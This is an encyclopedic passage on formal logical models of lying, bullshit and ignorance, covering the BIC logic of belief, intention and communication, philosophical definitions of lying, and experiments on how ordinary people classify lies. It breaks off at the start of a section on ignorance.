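# Formal models of deceptive and ignorant speech

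## Belief, intention and communication as logical operators

Formal models of deceptive and ignorant speech are attempts to define in logic what separates a lie from an honest mistake, a guess, bluster or a misleading truth. These distinctions come from philosophy, and artificial intelligence researchers took them up because a program that negotiates or converses cannot assume that everyone it deals with is sincere. Most of the models describe speakers by what they believe, intend and communicate. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) presents a logic with one operator for each, named BIC after the three. *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) instead describes FIDE, the Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities, which stores beliefs and goals in nested models of agents.

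### One sentence, four speakers

A tourist asks about the city museum, which is closed on Mondays. Four people each tell her, "The museum is open on Mondays." The first is a tout who knows it is closed that day but has Monday tickets to sell. The second is a longtime resident who remembers the old opening hours and believes they still apply. The third doesn't know whether it is open, and hopes the tourist has looked up the hours and will correct him. The fourth doesn't know or care, and only wants to seem knowledgeable about the city.

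The tout and the resident say the same false words, but the tout is lying and the resident is merely wrong because their states of mind differ. On the traditional definition, even a true statement can be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner under interrogation tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes the comrade is somewhere else, but by bad luck he is there. A formal account must therefore represent what people believe separately from what is true.

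### Assertion and its rules

All four speakers make an assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines as claiming that something is the case. Asserting a sentence takes more than uttering it. Someone who says "if the museum is open, I'll go" utters "the museum is open" without claiming it. The logician Gottlob Frege called this missing element assertoric force.

Speech act theory, the study of what people do in speaking, attaches a sincerity rule to assertion. In John Searle's version, speakers commit themselves to "a belief in the truth of the expressed proposition". A speaker who breaks this rule still makes an assertion. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory, compared a lie to a promise made with no intention of keeping it, which is still a promise. Philosophers disagree about how strict the rules of assertion are. Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert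 only what one knows, in which case the resident would be at fault. Under the weaker rule that one must assert only what one believes, he has done nothing wrong. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, centres the definition on commitment, which the speaker must acquire by explicitly presenting a proposition as true.

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) fitted such rules into a general account of talk as a cooperative activity. Two of his maxims of quality apply to the four speakers: "Do not say what you believe to be false", and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". The tout breaks the first, while the man fishing for a correction and the man showing off break the second. The resident arguably breaks neither, if thirty years next door count as evidence. Grice's maxims of quantity, which are to say as much as the exchange requires and no more, matter for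 people who mislead by leaving something out. Sakama and colleagues use the same division, classing lies and bullshit as violations of quality, and withheld information and half-truths as violations of quantity.

Grice also distinguished quietly violating a maxim, which is liable to mislead, from flouting it so blatantly that the hearer looks for another meaning. The tout depends on a quiet violation, because his sentence sells tickets only as long as the tourist thinks the tout is following the maxims.

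### Possible worlds

BIC uses possible-worlds semantics to calculate with phrases like "the speaker believes". A possible world is a complete way things might be, as far as the sentences under discussion are concerned. Let *p* be "the museum is open on Mondays". Worlds differ in whether *p* is true and in what people believe. The theory represents an agent's beliefs by the set of worlds that the agent has not ruled out. The agent believes *p* when *p* is true in every world in this set. If *p* is true in some and false in others, the agent has no belief either way. The resident's belief in *p* is false simply because the worlds he has ruled out, those in which the museum closes on Mondays, include the real one.

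Each agent *a* has a relation that leads from any world to the worlds compatible with what *a* believes there. B_a *p* is true at a world when *p* is true at every world the relation leads to from it.

Sakama and colleagues treat intention and communication in the same way as belief. I_a *p* (agent *a* intends that *p*) is true when *p* holds in every world compatible with *a*'s intention, and C_ab *p* (*a* communicates *p* to *b*) is true when *p* holds in every world compatible with what *a* communicates to *b*. One can build every sentence of the language from these operators together with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) traces the three operators to earlier work by Marco Colombetti.

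The communication operator stands for any method of informing someone, spoken or not, and the hearer receives the information at the moment the speaker sends it. Unlike assertion, the operator does not include the commitment that Searle and Marsili write about.

A sentence about belief is itself true or false at a world, so operators can be nested. Heidenreich illustrates I_a B_b *p* with an estate agent who intends that a customer believe the flat is renovated. The order of the operators matters, and such a formula is read from the outside in. One first follows *a*'s intention arrows, then *b*'s belief arrows from each world they reach. Without B_b, the formula I_a *p* would mean that the estate agent intends the flat to be renovated. A further layer gives I_a B_b B_a *p*, which means that *a* intends *b* to believe that *a* believes *p*.

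### The axioms

Without restrictions on the arrows, the operators would obey almost no logical laws. The restrictions for belief give it a standard logic, KD45, named after its four axioms.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | B_a p ∧ B_a(p → q) → B_a q | Agents believe what follows from their beliefs |
| D | ¬B_a ⊥ | Nobody believes a contradiction (⊥) |
| 4 | B_a p → B_a B_a p | Agents who believe something believe that they do |
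| 5 | ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p | Agents who do not believe something believe that they do not |

Axioms D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a condition on the arrows. Axiom D requires at least one arrow from every world. Axiom 4 requires that wherever two arrows run in succession, a direct arrow also runs from the first world to the last. Axiom 5 requires that if arrows run from one world to two others, those two also have arrows to each other. The table has no axiom B_a *p* → *p*, which would make every belief true and bring the operator closer to knowledge.

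Intention and communication obey only K and D. D implies that nobody can intend or communicate a contradiction. For communication, this is an idealisation, because people do contradict themselves, sometimes within a sentence, and BIC cannot represent this.

Six bridge axioms then tie the three operators together.

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| I_a p → B_a I_a p | Agents believe that they have the intentions they have |
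| ¬I_a p → B_a ¬I_a p | Agents believe that they lack the intentions they lack |
| C_ab p → B_a C_ab p | Speakers believe that they are communicating what they communicate |
| ¬C_ab p → B_a ¬C_ab p | Speakers believe that they are not communicating what they do not communicate |
| C_ab p → I_a C_ab p | All communication is intentional |
| ¬C_ab p → I_a ¬C_ab p | All non-communication is intentional |

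Under the first four assumptions, agents are aware of their own mental states and acts. The last two are harder to accept. The fifth rules out revealing something by accident, and the sixth implies that a tout who never thinks to mention the museum café's prices intends not to mention them.

The system also has two rules of inference. One can infer *q* from *p* and *p* → *q*, and if *p* is a theorem, so are B_a *p*, I_a *p* and C_ab *p*. The theorems are exactly the sentences that hold at every world of every model whose arrows meet the required conditions.

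### A small model

Three worlds are enough to represent the tout (*a*) and the tourist (*b*). Each cell in the last four columns gives the world the arrow leads to.

| World | p | B_a | B_b | I_a | C_ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | w | w | u | v |
| u | false | u | v | u | v |
| v | true | v | v | u | v |

All the remaining relations, such as the tourist's own intentions, can lead from every world to *v*. The belief relations satisfy D, 4 and 5 because every belief arrow ends at a world whose only belief arrow for the same agent loops back to itself. The bridge axioms hold because each intention or communication relation leads to the same single world from every world.

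Now take *w* as the real world, where the museum is closed on Mondays.

- The tout's only belief arrow from *w* leads back to *w*, where *p* is false. So B_a ¬*p* holds: he believes the museum is closed.
- His communication arrow leads to *v*, where *p* is true. So C_ab *p* holds.
- His intention arrow leads to *u*. From *u* the tourist's belief arrow leads to *v*, where *p* is true, so at *u* she believes *p*. Hence I_a B_b *p* holds at *w*.

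Those three conditions together define a lie in BIC. The table also shows that I_a *p* fails, since *p* is false at *u*, so the tout intends the tourist to believe *p* but does not intend the museum to open. At *w* the tourist still believes ¬*p*, so the tout has not succeeded, at least not yet.

Small changes to the tout's belief arrows give models of the other speakers. If his arrow from *w* goes to *v* instead, he believes *p*, like the resident. If he has arrows from both *w* and *v* to both *w* and *v*, he believes neither *p* nor ¬*p*, like the man fishing for a correction and the man showing off. Those two differ in what they want, so no change to the belief arrows will distinguish them.

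### Sincere communication and Moore's sentence

Sakama and colleagues define sincere communication as communicating what one believes:

SINC_ab(p) = C_ab p ∧ B_a p

A stronger version, intentional sincere communication, adds the condition I_a B_b *p*. The resident meets both definitions if he intends the tourist to believe him, even though he is wrong.

The definition yields a result about a sentence that puzzled G. E. Moore, "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining." The sentence can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, yet it sounds absurd as an assertion. In symbols it is *p* ∧ ¬B_a *p*. Suppose that *a* communicates it sincerely.

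1. By the definition, *a* believes it: B_a(p ∧ ¬B_a p).
2. To believe a conjunction is to believe both halves: B_a p and B_a ¬B_a p.
3. By axiom 4, the first half gives B_a B_a p.
4. So *a* believes both B_a p and ¬B_a p, which axiom D forbids.

Nobody, then, can sincerely communicate a Moore sentence about their own beliefs. The proof shows that nobody can believe such a sentence. It does not involve the communication operator, so someone might still communicate the sentence insincerely.

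Moore's own explanation was that a speaker who asserts *p* implies that he believes it. BIC can express this as an optional assumption, C_ab *p* → C_ab B_a *p*. Anyone who communicates the Moore sentence then communicates both B_a *p* and ¬B_a *p*, which axiom D for communication also forbids. The sentence therefore cannot be communicated, even insincerely. That seems too strong, since people can say it and hearers can understand them. The weaker result, without the optional assumption, fits better, and the hearer's assumption that speakers are sincere explains the oddity.

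### Describing a speaker and reading one

The formula B_a ¬*p* describes the tout's state of mind, and its truth does not depend on whether anybody suspects him. The tourist can judge his state of mind only from what he says, so her suspicion needs another formula, B_b B_a ¬*p*, which means that she believes he believes the museum is closed. Beliefs can be false, so the second formula does not imply the first, and she may suspect the honest resident while trusting the tout.

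Sakama and colleagues use their definitions in the first way and do not address how the hearer interprets the speaker. Isaac and Bridewell study that interpretation. When a speaker denies a proposition *p* that the hearer believes, the hearer may attribute the denial to false belief, ignorance, bullshit or a lie. Each diagnosis ascribes a different set of beliefs and goals to the speaker, and none depends on whether the hearer is right about *p*.

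*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants watched an agent solve a puzzle with doors, keys and hidden objects, and judged what it wanted and believed. The paper's model first inferred the agent's mental state from its actions, then used epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, to evaluate statements about that state. It matched the human judgements much better than pure logical deduction did. To capture how people attribute beliefs, the logic therefore seems to need a theory of how they infer beliefs from behaviour, which neither BIC nor FIDE provides.

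### Intentions and goals

An intention in BIC is present-directed, meaning that it is part of what the agent is doing now. When the tout speaks, he intends the tourist to believe that the museum is open. A goal in FIDE is any state of affairs that an agent wants, near or remote, including states of other people's minds. The tout's goal is to sell his tickets, and for Isaac and Bridewell an intent to deceive generally follows from a more important goal like this one. Goals can also outrank one another, as when the wish for a sale overrides the norm of saying only what one believes. BIC does not rank intentions, but under its strict logic agents intend whatever follows from their intentions. FIDE has no formal logic, so it places no comparable demand on goals.

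### Logical omniscience

Axiom K and the rule about theorems make agents in BIC logically omniscient, meaning that they believe every theorem and every logical consequence of their beliefs. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, attribute it to possible-worlds semantics in general, and do not try to fix it.

The flaw can make an honest speaker count as a liar. A hotel clerk might believe that the museum closes on public holidays and that next Monday is a public holiday, but never have connected the two. When a tourist asks about next Monday, he says in good faith that the museum will be open, and he intends the tourist to believe it. But by axiom K he believes that it will be closed, so he meets all three conditions for a lie. By axiom 4 and the bridge axioms, he also believes that he is lying.

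## Lying: saying what one believes false

The three conditions that made the tout a liar in BIC come from a definition that philosophers have long argued about. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls traditional, people lie when they make a statement to another person that they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. Each part of this definition has critics, and the sharpest recent disagreement is about the intention.

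### Statement, addressee and believed falsity

Making a statement means using signs that have a conventional meaning. People can therefore lie by nodding or in Morse code, but not by faking a limp or wearing a police uniform they have no right to. Without this condition, lying would be the same as deliberate deception. The psychologist Paul Ekman accepts this and counts withholding information as lying. Even on the traditional definition, silence can count as a statement if everyone understands it as an answer. A California court convicted a prospective juror, Eric Meza, of perjury after he failed to raise his hand in response to questions, because it took his silence as a "no".

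In BIC, lying can be nonverbal, because the communication operator covers any way of informing someone. A man who puts on a police uniform to inform people that he is an officer satisfies the same formula as a man who says he is one.

The addressee condition excludes talk to an empty room and, more controversially, talk meant for an eavesdropper. Suppose two criminals believe the FBI is tapping their phone, and one tells the other, "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow," to send the agents to the wrong place. He deceives the agents if they believe him, but he is not addressing them, and his partner knows the statement is false. The philosopher Glen Newey thinks this is a lie and extends the definition to anyone the speaker believes is listening. With *c* for the eavesdropper, one could write the extended case in BIC as C_ab *p* ∧ B_a ¬*p* ∧ I_a B_c *p*.

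The speaker and addressee may also be the same person, as in what Kant called internal lies. BIC allows these unless one adds the assumption, which Sakama and colleagues call rational balance, that people who believe something do not intend to stop believing it. A man lying to himself about *p* believes ¬*p* and intends to believe *p*. Since beliefs are consistent, he also intends not to believe ¬*p*, which violates rational balance.

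The third condition, believed falsity, excludes honest mistakes such as the resident's. It also makes Sartre's prisoner a liar, although what he told the guards was true. Dictionaries often require a lie to be false as well, and so does the philosopher Thomas Carson, though he is willing to drop the requirement. The BIC formula could easily include it as one more conjunct, ¬*p*, but whether someone had lied would then depend partly on luck.

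Other critics find the condition too demanding. For Carson, it is enough that the speaker does not believe the statement or thinks it probably false. Seana Shiffrin likewise says that a speaker who is agnostic about a statement but asserts it without qualification is lying. On this view, the man lies when he tells the tourist that the museum is open with no idea whether it is, but in BIC he is bullshitting. BIC also has no degrees of belief, so it cannot represent a speaker who thinks a statement probably false.

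Finally, under this condition, people who deceive by telling the truth, whether by implication or by double bluff, do not lie. In an old joke, a traveller named Pavel says that he is going to Pinsk. His companion Trofim calls him a liar, because he thinks Pavel really is going to Pinsk and said so to make Trofim believe he was going to Minsk. Even if that was Pavel's plan, he said what he believed, so he did not lie.

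### The intention that the hearer believe it

The intention condition explains why actors, novelists and people telling jokes are not usually lying when they say things they believe false. For the same reason, a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" is not lying if he expects the visitor to understand this as a polite refusal. White lies are still lies, because the speaker wants to be believed, as when a husband calls his wife's ugly new dress flattering. The intention need not succeed, so a pupil who says she has no homework when she knows she has some is lying even if nobody believes her.

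A joke can be a lie under the traditional definition, because the definition requires a statement but not an assertion. For example, a con man in a shabby bar says, "Yeah, I am a billionaire. That's why I am in this dive," hoping his victim will take him for a rich man in disguise. Philosophers who require a lie to be an assertion would say he has deceived his victim without lying.

The requirement that a liar intend to deceive is harder to state when the hearer already knows the truth. Suppose an FBI agent is working undercover in a criminal organisation, and the boss has found him out without the agent suspecting it. The boss tells him, "There are no informants in my organisation." The boss can hardly intend the agent to believe this, since the agent is an informant. He wants the agent to believe that the boss believes it, and so to go on feeling safe.

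Sakama and colleagues therefore have two formulas. In a lie about truth, the speaker wants the hearer to believe the statement:

LIE_ab(p) = C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p

In a lie about truthfulness, the speaker wants the hearer to believe that the speaker believes it:

LIE^B_ab(p) = C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p

In a model with four worlds, the boss (*a*) can satisfy the second formula without satisfying the first. Let *p* be "there are no informants in the organisation", and let *w* be the real world. The arrows work as in the tout's model, and the remaining relations can all lead to *y*.

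| World | p | B_a | B_b | I_a | C_ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | w | w | u | y |
| u | false | u | x | u | y |
| x | false | y | x | u | y |
| y | true | y | y | u | y |

At *w* the boss believes ¬*p* and communicates *p*, the statement that there are no informants. His intention arrow leads from *w* to *u*, and the agent's belief arrow leads from *u* to *x*. Since *p* is false at *x*, I_a B_b *p* fails at *w*, so the boss does not intend the agent to believe *p*. But the boss's belief arrow leads from *x* to *y*, where *p* is true, so he believes *p* at *x*. I_a B_b B_a *p* therefore holds at *w*, which means the boss intends the agent to believe that the boss believes *p*.

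The boss's intention is stipulated in this model. BIC has no rule against intending what one believes impossible, so in another model he could intend the agent to believe *p* while believing that the agent knows *p* is false. The claim that he cannot intend this is a plausible philosophical assumption about intention.

The reverse case is a confidence trick. Sarah wants Andrew to buy shares in Cadbury, so she wants him to believe that Kraft is about to make a takeover bid. Andrew distrusts her, so she has an accomplice he trusts tell him that the bid is coming and that Sarah thinks it is not. Then she tells Andrew that the bid is coming. She intends him to believe this, but she does not intend him to believe that she believes it. Her statement is a lie about truth but not about truthfulness, so neither formula implies the other.

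James Mahon, a philosopher who has compared many definitions of lying, accepts either intention, so his definition in BIC is LIE_ab(p) ∨ LIE^B_ab(p). Under this definition, the boss and Sarah are both liars. Harry Frankfurt thinks a liar must also intend the hearer to believe that the statement is sincere, in which case neither would be a liar.

Sakama and colleagues prove that a lie about truthfulness concerning *p* is also an ordinary lie about truth concerning the speaker's belief in *p*, if anyone who communicates *p* also communicates that they believe it. This is the optional assumption used earlier for Moore's sentence. Under this assumption, the boss communicates B_a *p*. He believes ¬*p*, so he does not believe *p*, and by axiom 5 he believes that he does not. He also intends the agent to believe B_a *p*. His lie about informants is therefore also a lie about his own beliefs.

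### Breaches of trust

Some philosophers think these definitions leave out what makes lying distinctive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call lying a breach of faith. For them, speakers assert something only if they believe the hearer is justified in taking them to be sincere. Kant described a thief who seizes a man by the throat and demands to know where his money is. If the man says he has none, he has not lied on Chisholm and Feehan's account, because he does not believe the thief is justified in taking him to be sincere. Carson objects that, by the same reasoning, a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who he knows distrust him.

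Charles Fried argues that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, so a liar makes and breaks a promise at the same moment. He thinks that what Kant's victim tells the thief can be a lie. Hugo Grotius, in the seventeenth century, held that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely. On this view, nobody can lie to small children, who lack the right, or to a sick friend who would willingly give it up for the comfort of a false belief. Critics reply that people plainly can lie in such cases, whether or not they should, and that refusing to call these statements lies makes them too easy to excuse. BIC cannot express any of these proposals because it has no operators for promises, rights or justification.

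### Bald-faced lies

A bald-faced lie is one that the speaker does not expect anybody to believe. Carson gives two examples. In one, a student who cheated on an exam tells the dean he did not. He knows that the dean knows he is guilty, but the dean never punishes students who do not confess. In the other, a witness who fears the defendant's friends testifies falsely despite overwhelming evidence, hoping only to stay alive. Carson thinks both are lying. If so, lying does not require an intention to deceive.

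Carson instead separates lies from jokes by saying that liars warrant, or guarantee, the truth of what they say. But he also says that it makes no sense to guarantee something one is not inviting others to believe. He concludes that hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their final price, and expect the same from each other, guarantee nothing and so do not lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the student and the witness seem to be in the same position as the negotiators. Carson's definition may therefore exclude the cases he designed it for. Jennifer Saul, who has a similar definition, is unsure whether people forced to repeat the slogans of a totalitarian state are lying.

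Roy Sorensen drops the warranty condition and defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. He says a statement need only be believable to someone with no other information to count as an assertion. In one of his examples, a doctor in an Iraqi hospital tells a journalist "I see no uniforms" while both can see patients wearing them. Jessica Keiser replies that such remarks are not assertions, and Carson objects that Sorensen never fully defines assertion.

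Don Fallis first proposed that people lie when they say what they believe false and believe that Grice's maxim against doing so is in force. Irony is a counterexample. Mark Antony calls Brutus an honourable man without believing it and is subject to the maxim, but he wants the crowd to understand the opposite. Fallis now also requires that the speaker intend to communicate something false by saying it. This excludes Antony but includes a guilty suspect who tells the police "I did not do it". Marta Dynel doubts that the suspect meets this requirement if he is a bald-faced liar, since he may only be communicating something true, such as that the police will never get a conviction. Fallis answers that the suspect still wants the police to accept his actual words for the purposes of the conversation.

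That answer is close to Andreas Stokke's definition, which relies on common ground, the information that everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes. To assert something is to say it and thereby propose adding it to the common ground. The student proposes that he and the dean proceed as if he had not cheated, while Antony makes no such proposal about Brutus. But people can accept things in this sense as a mere pretence. Two party guests may go on calling someone "the man drinking a martini" although both know his drink is not a martini. If acceptance involves no more than this, proposing it seems too weak to be an assertion. If it involves more, it is doubtful that the student expects it from the dean.

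Some philosophers defend the intention condition against the examples by denying that bald-faced lies are lies, as Keiser does. Patrick Leland gives this reply for the witness, whose coerced testimony he does not regard as genuine assertion. Jörg Meibauer instead thinks that the student and the witness do intend to deceive. Jennifer Lackey weakens the condition so that an intention to conceal information is enough, though Fallis denies that bald-faced liars conceal anything.

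Krstić (2021) describes a case that is harder to dismiss. Tony, a murderer, is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police come to the door. Pinocchio wants to give him away but is afraid of him. The police know that Pinocchio's nose grows when he intends to lie, and Tony does not. So Pinocchio tells the police that Tony is definitely not there, wanting them to conclude that this is false. Unlike cases in which everyone already knows the facts, the police did not know where Tony was. Krstić argues that Pinocchio tells a genuine lie without intending to deceive. Pinocchio indeed does not intend to deceive the police, but he does want Tony to believe, falsely, that he is protecting him. On Newey's wider definition, which includes people listening in, Pinocchio still intends to deceive.

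In BIC, a bald-faced liar satisfies C_ab *p* ∧ B_a ¬*p* but lacks the intention that the definition requires. Removing this requirement would classify bald-faced liars as liars, but it would also classify Antony and everyone who tells a joke as liars, because the communication operator does not distinguish asserting from merely saying. Anyone who agrees with Sorensen or Stokke would need to add an operator for assertion.

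### Lies with an objective

The tout wants the tourist to believe that the museum is open because he wants her to buy a ticket. Sakama and colleagues represent such motives with a formula for lying about *p* with an objective *q*:

O-LIE_ab(p, q) = I_a B_b q ∧ ¬B_a B_b q ∧ B_a B_b(p → q) ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p

In the example, *a* is a salesperson, *b* is a customer, *p* means "the product is of high quality", and *q* means "the customer will buy it".

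- The salesperson intends the customer to believe *q*, and does not believe that the customer believes it yet: I_a B_b *q* ∧ ¬B_a B_b *q*.
- The salesperson believes that the customer believes that if the product is of high quality, she will buy it: B_a B_b(*p* → *q*).
- The salesperson believes that the quality is not high, and says that it is: B_a ¬*p* ∧ C_ab *p*.

The salesperson wants the customer to buy, but the formula includes only the customer's belief that she will. BIC has no action operator, so it cannot express the purchase itself.

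The formula also omits I_a B_b *p*, the intention that the hearer believe the lie itself. Sakama and colleagues defend this with the example of a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She does not care whether he believes she is cooking, as long as he believes that she cannot talk. However, the servant who says "Madam is not at home" also satisfies the formula for a lie with an objective, although he is not lying by the traditional definition. He wants the visitor to believe that she cannot see him now, and expects him to agree that someone who is out cannot receive visitors. The formula does not require *q* to be false, or the speaker to think it is.

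When the objective is the lie itself, O-LIE_ab(p, p) is equivalent to LIE_ab(p) together with ¬B_a B_b *p*. This means that the speaker lies about *p* and does not think the hearer already believes it.

### Three consequences of the formulas

Adding a lie to a true statement makes the whole a lie. Suppose the tout says, "The museum is open on Mondays, and it has a fine collection of maps." He believes the first half (*p*) is false and the second half (*q*) is true, and he wants the tourist to believe both.

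1. He communicates *p* and he communicates *q*, so he communicates *p* ∧ *q*.
2. He believes ¬*p*. A conjunction with a false half is false, so he believes ¬(*p* ∧ *q*).
3. He intends the tourist to believe *p* and intends her to believe *q*, so he intends her to believe *p* ∧ *q*.

These are the three conditions for LIE_ab(p ∧ q). The converse fails, since a job applicant who claims to be good at typing and technical writing, but can only type, lies about the conjunction without lying about typing. An applicant can also lie about a conjunction without lying about either half. If she knows that one of her two referees dislikes her, but not which, she lies when she says that both admire her, but she doesn't lie about either one individually because she doesn't believe of either that he dislikes her.

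Liars also believe that they are lying. Formally, LIE_ab(p) implies B_a LIE_ab(p). By axiom 4 and the bridge axioms, they believe each of the three parts, and therefore the conjunction.

The axioms also imply the converse, that people who believe they are lying are lying. If someone is not lying, at least one of the three parts of the definition is missing. Axiom 5 or one of the negative bridge axioms then implies that the person believes it is missing, and by axiom D the person cannot also believe it is present. This result depends on the definition not requiring *p* to be false. If it did, Sartre's prisoner would wrongly believe that he was lying.

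### Rival formulas

Barry O'Neill's 2003 definition, C_ab *p* ∧ B_a ¬*p*, looks like the BIC formula without the intention, but his communication operator includes the intention. For O'Neill, *a* communicates *p* to *b* exactly when it is a common belief between them that *a* intends the communication to take place and intends *b* to believe that *a* believes *p*. Everyone who lies in his sense therefore has the intention found in a lie about truthfulness. The definition counts the crime boss as a liar and does not treat a speaker who wants the hearer to believe *p* itself as a special case.

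Athanassios Tzouvaras, in 1998, used knowledge instead of belief. His logic has an operator K for what the speaker knows and an operator U for what the speaker utters. It has no hearer and no intention. He gives three definitions of lying about *p*:

- L1: (¬K*p* ∧ U*p*) ∨ (¬K¬*p* ∧ U¬*p*), uttering something one does not know to be true.
- L2: (K*p* ∧ U¬*p*) ∨ (K¬*p* ∧ U*p*), uttering something one knows to be false.
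- L3: (U*p* ∨ U¬*p*) ∧ ¬K*p* ∧ ¬K¬*p*, uttering something one knows neither to be true nor to be false.

Knowledge implies truth, so the choice of operator affects who counts as a liar. Under L2 a lie must be false, so Sartre's prisoner did not lie. Under L1 the honest resident is a liar, because the museum is closed on Mondays and he therefore cannot know that it is open. He is also a liar under L3.

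Tzouvaras was chiefly interested in the sentence "I am lying". If lying means saying something false, the sentence seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. Under L1 the paradox disappears. Let *s* be the sentence, and suppose the speaker utters it and does not utter its negation. Then *s* amounts to the claim that the speaker does not know *s*. If the speaker knew *s*, then *s* would be true, so the speaker would not know it. Therefore the speaker does not know *s*, which makes *s* true.

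Heidenreich tested published definitions against five criteria. A correct definition must include a statement, an addressee, a belief that the statement is false, and an intention to deceive, and it must not require the deception to succeed. Heidenreich applied these criteria to O'Neill's formula, to one that Martin Caminada published in 2009, and to the definition in *A logical account of lying* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010). The last definition is the same as the formula for a lie about truth.

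| Criterion | O'Neill: C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p | Caminada: C_a p ∧ B_a ¬p | BIC: C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | yes | yes | yes |
| Addressee | yes | no | yes |
| Believed false | yes | yes | yes |
| Intention to deceive | no | no | yes |
| Success not required | yes | yes | yes |

Heidenreich also examined definitions designed for software agents. In one by Chiaki Sakama, an agent lies when it adds statements to what it knows and its knowledge contradicts at least one of them. This definition meets all the criteria, although the statement, the addressee and the intention are implicit in the framework. Two other definitions did not meet all the criteria. One by Elizabeth Sklar and colleagues, in which an agent argues for a claim using premises it does not hold, does not include an intention to deceive. The other, by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, counts agents as lying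 when they put forward arguments they do not accept, even if they do not believe those arguments are false.

Among the modal-logic definitions, only the BIC one satisfies all of Heidenreich's criteria, but those criteria come from the traditional definition, which the BIC formula translates almost word for word. Sorensen would reject the intention criterion and count its absence from Caminada's formula as a merit. O'Neill's definition fails that criterion only because the intention in his logic concerns what the speaker believes. The formula for a lie about truthfulness would fail for the same reason, although Mahon accepts that intention as sufficient. The scores measure how closely each formula follows the traditional definition, not whether that definition is right.

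### What people call a lie

Since "lie" is an everyday word, experimenters have asked ordinary speakers to judge the disputed cases. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested a statement that the speaker believes is false but that turns out to be true. In their story, a girl who has not studied for a test tells her mother that she is sick. To her surprise, she really is sick, and she develops measles later that day. Of 68 people, 50 said that she had lied, 14 said that she had not, and four could not say. On a scale from 1 for "not a lie" to 7 for "a lie", the average rating was 5.16. Across all their stories, whether a statement was false affected people's judgments less than whether the speaker believed it or meant to deceive. Coleman and Kay concluded that lying has typical features, which a particular lie may have to a greater or lesser degree.

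Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, criticised this experiment because the stories differed in more than whether the statement was true, and because the participants knew its purpose. They ran three experiments of their own. In all three, federal agents ask a man named Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store.

In the first experiment, with 170 US residents, Jacob either honestly names the brother's house or tries to protect Mary by naming the grocery store. Participants simply chose whether he had lied or told the truth. When he was dishonest but accidentally right, 78.3% said he had lied, compared with 8% when he was honest but wrong. The traditional definition predicts this result, but Turri and Turri suspected that participants were answering from Jacob's point of view or using the word "lie" to express disapproval.

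In the second experiment, Turri and Turri gave 167 people options that separated trying to lie from succeeding. When Jacob's dishonest statement was true, 88% chose "tried to tell a lie but failed", and only two out of 41 said he had succeeded. In the third, 80 people chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied". When Jacob's statement was false, 90% said he did lie, and when it was true, only 10% did. They concluded that a lie must be false.

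Alex Wiegmann and colleagues replied in 2016 that the answer options had misled people. On the traditional view, someone who tries to lie by saying what he believes false does lie. In BIC, as shown above, someone who thinks he lied cannot be mistaken. Participants who understood lying this way might have made sense of the odd options by taking "failed" to mean that Jacob failed to say something false. Wiegmann's group repeated the second and third experiments with options that also stated whether what Jacob said was true, for example "actually did lie although what he said turned out to be true". In these versions, 72% and 81% said that Jacob had lied. The group also tested the original format on a man who makes a promise, tries to keep it and fails. Most people chose "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he had made one.

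In 2021 Turri and Turri ran another test, using a story about a woman named Karen who thinks that her children swam in a neighbour's pool. She tells him that they did not, which happens to be true. 74% of participants chose the answer that she "thinks she lied but did not actually lie". Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), with John Turri among them, cited this series of results as evidence that falsity is essential to lying. But when later experimenters asked people who had chosen that answer whether they meant that Karen had lied, 58% said yes. When the options stated that what she said was factually true, 82% of 150 people still said that she lied. The balance of evidence now favours the traditional condition, though false statements may still be more typical lies, as Coleman and Kay thought.

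The evidence on bald-faced lies is less settled. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, by Arico and Fallis, reports an early experiment that tested three leading definitions on such cases. Chernak and colleagues count the results as initial evidence against the intention condition. But *Bald-Faced Lies*, a 2019 handbook chapter by Meibauer, reports that ordinary speakers often regard bald-faced lies as both lies and deceptive. If so, these cases cannot show that people recognise lies without deception.

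More recent experiments used cases like Pinocchio's, in which a blush or a growing nose gives the speaker away. Most participants judged these to be lies told without intent to deceive. Three other experiments compared knowingly false explanations that differed only in whether the speaker meant to deceive. People were more willing to call the deceptive ones lies. Both findings make sense if an intention to deceive makes something a clearer case of lying but isn't necessary. BIC cannot represent that, because each condition in its definitions is either required or absent.

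## Ignorance: having no belief about what one says

The man who hopes the tourist will correct him and the man who wants to seem knowledgeable have no belief about whether the museum is open on Mondays, so in BIC neither is lying. But people also call someone ignorant who, like the resident, has a false belief. Logicians have used the word "ignorance" for at least four conditions, and only one of them rules out lying.

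### Four conditions

Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, compare these conditions in a logic that has an operator K for knowledge as well as B for belief. In this logic, people know only truths, believe whatever they know, and know that they know it. Their beliefs are consistent but can be false. For a single agent, the conditions are:

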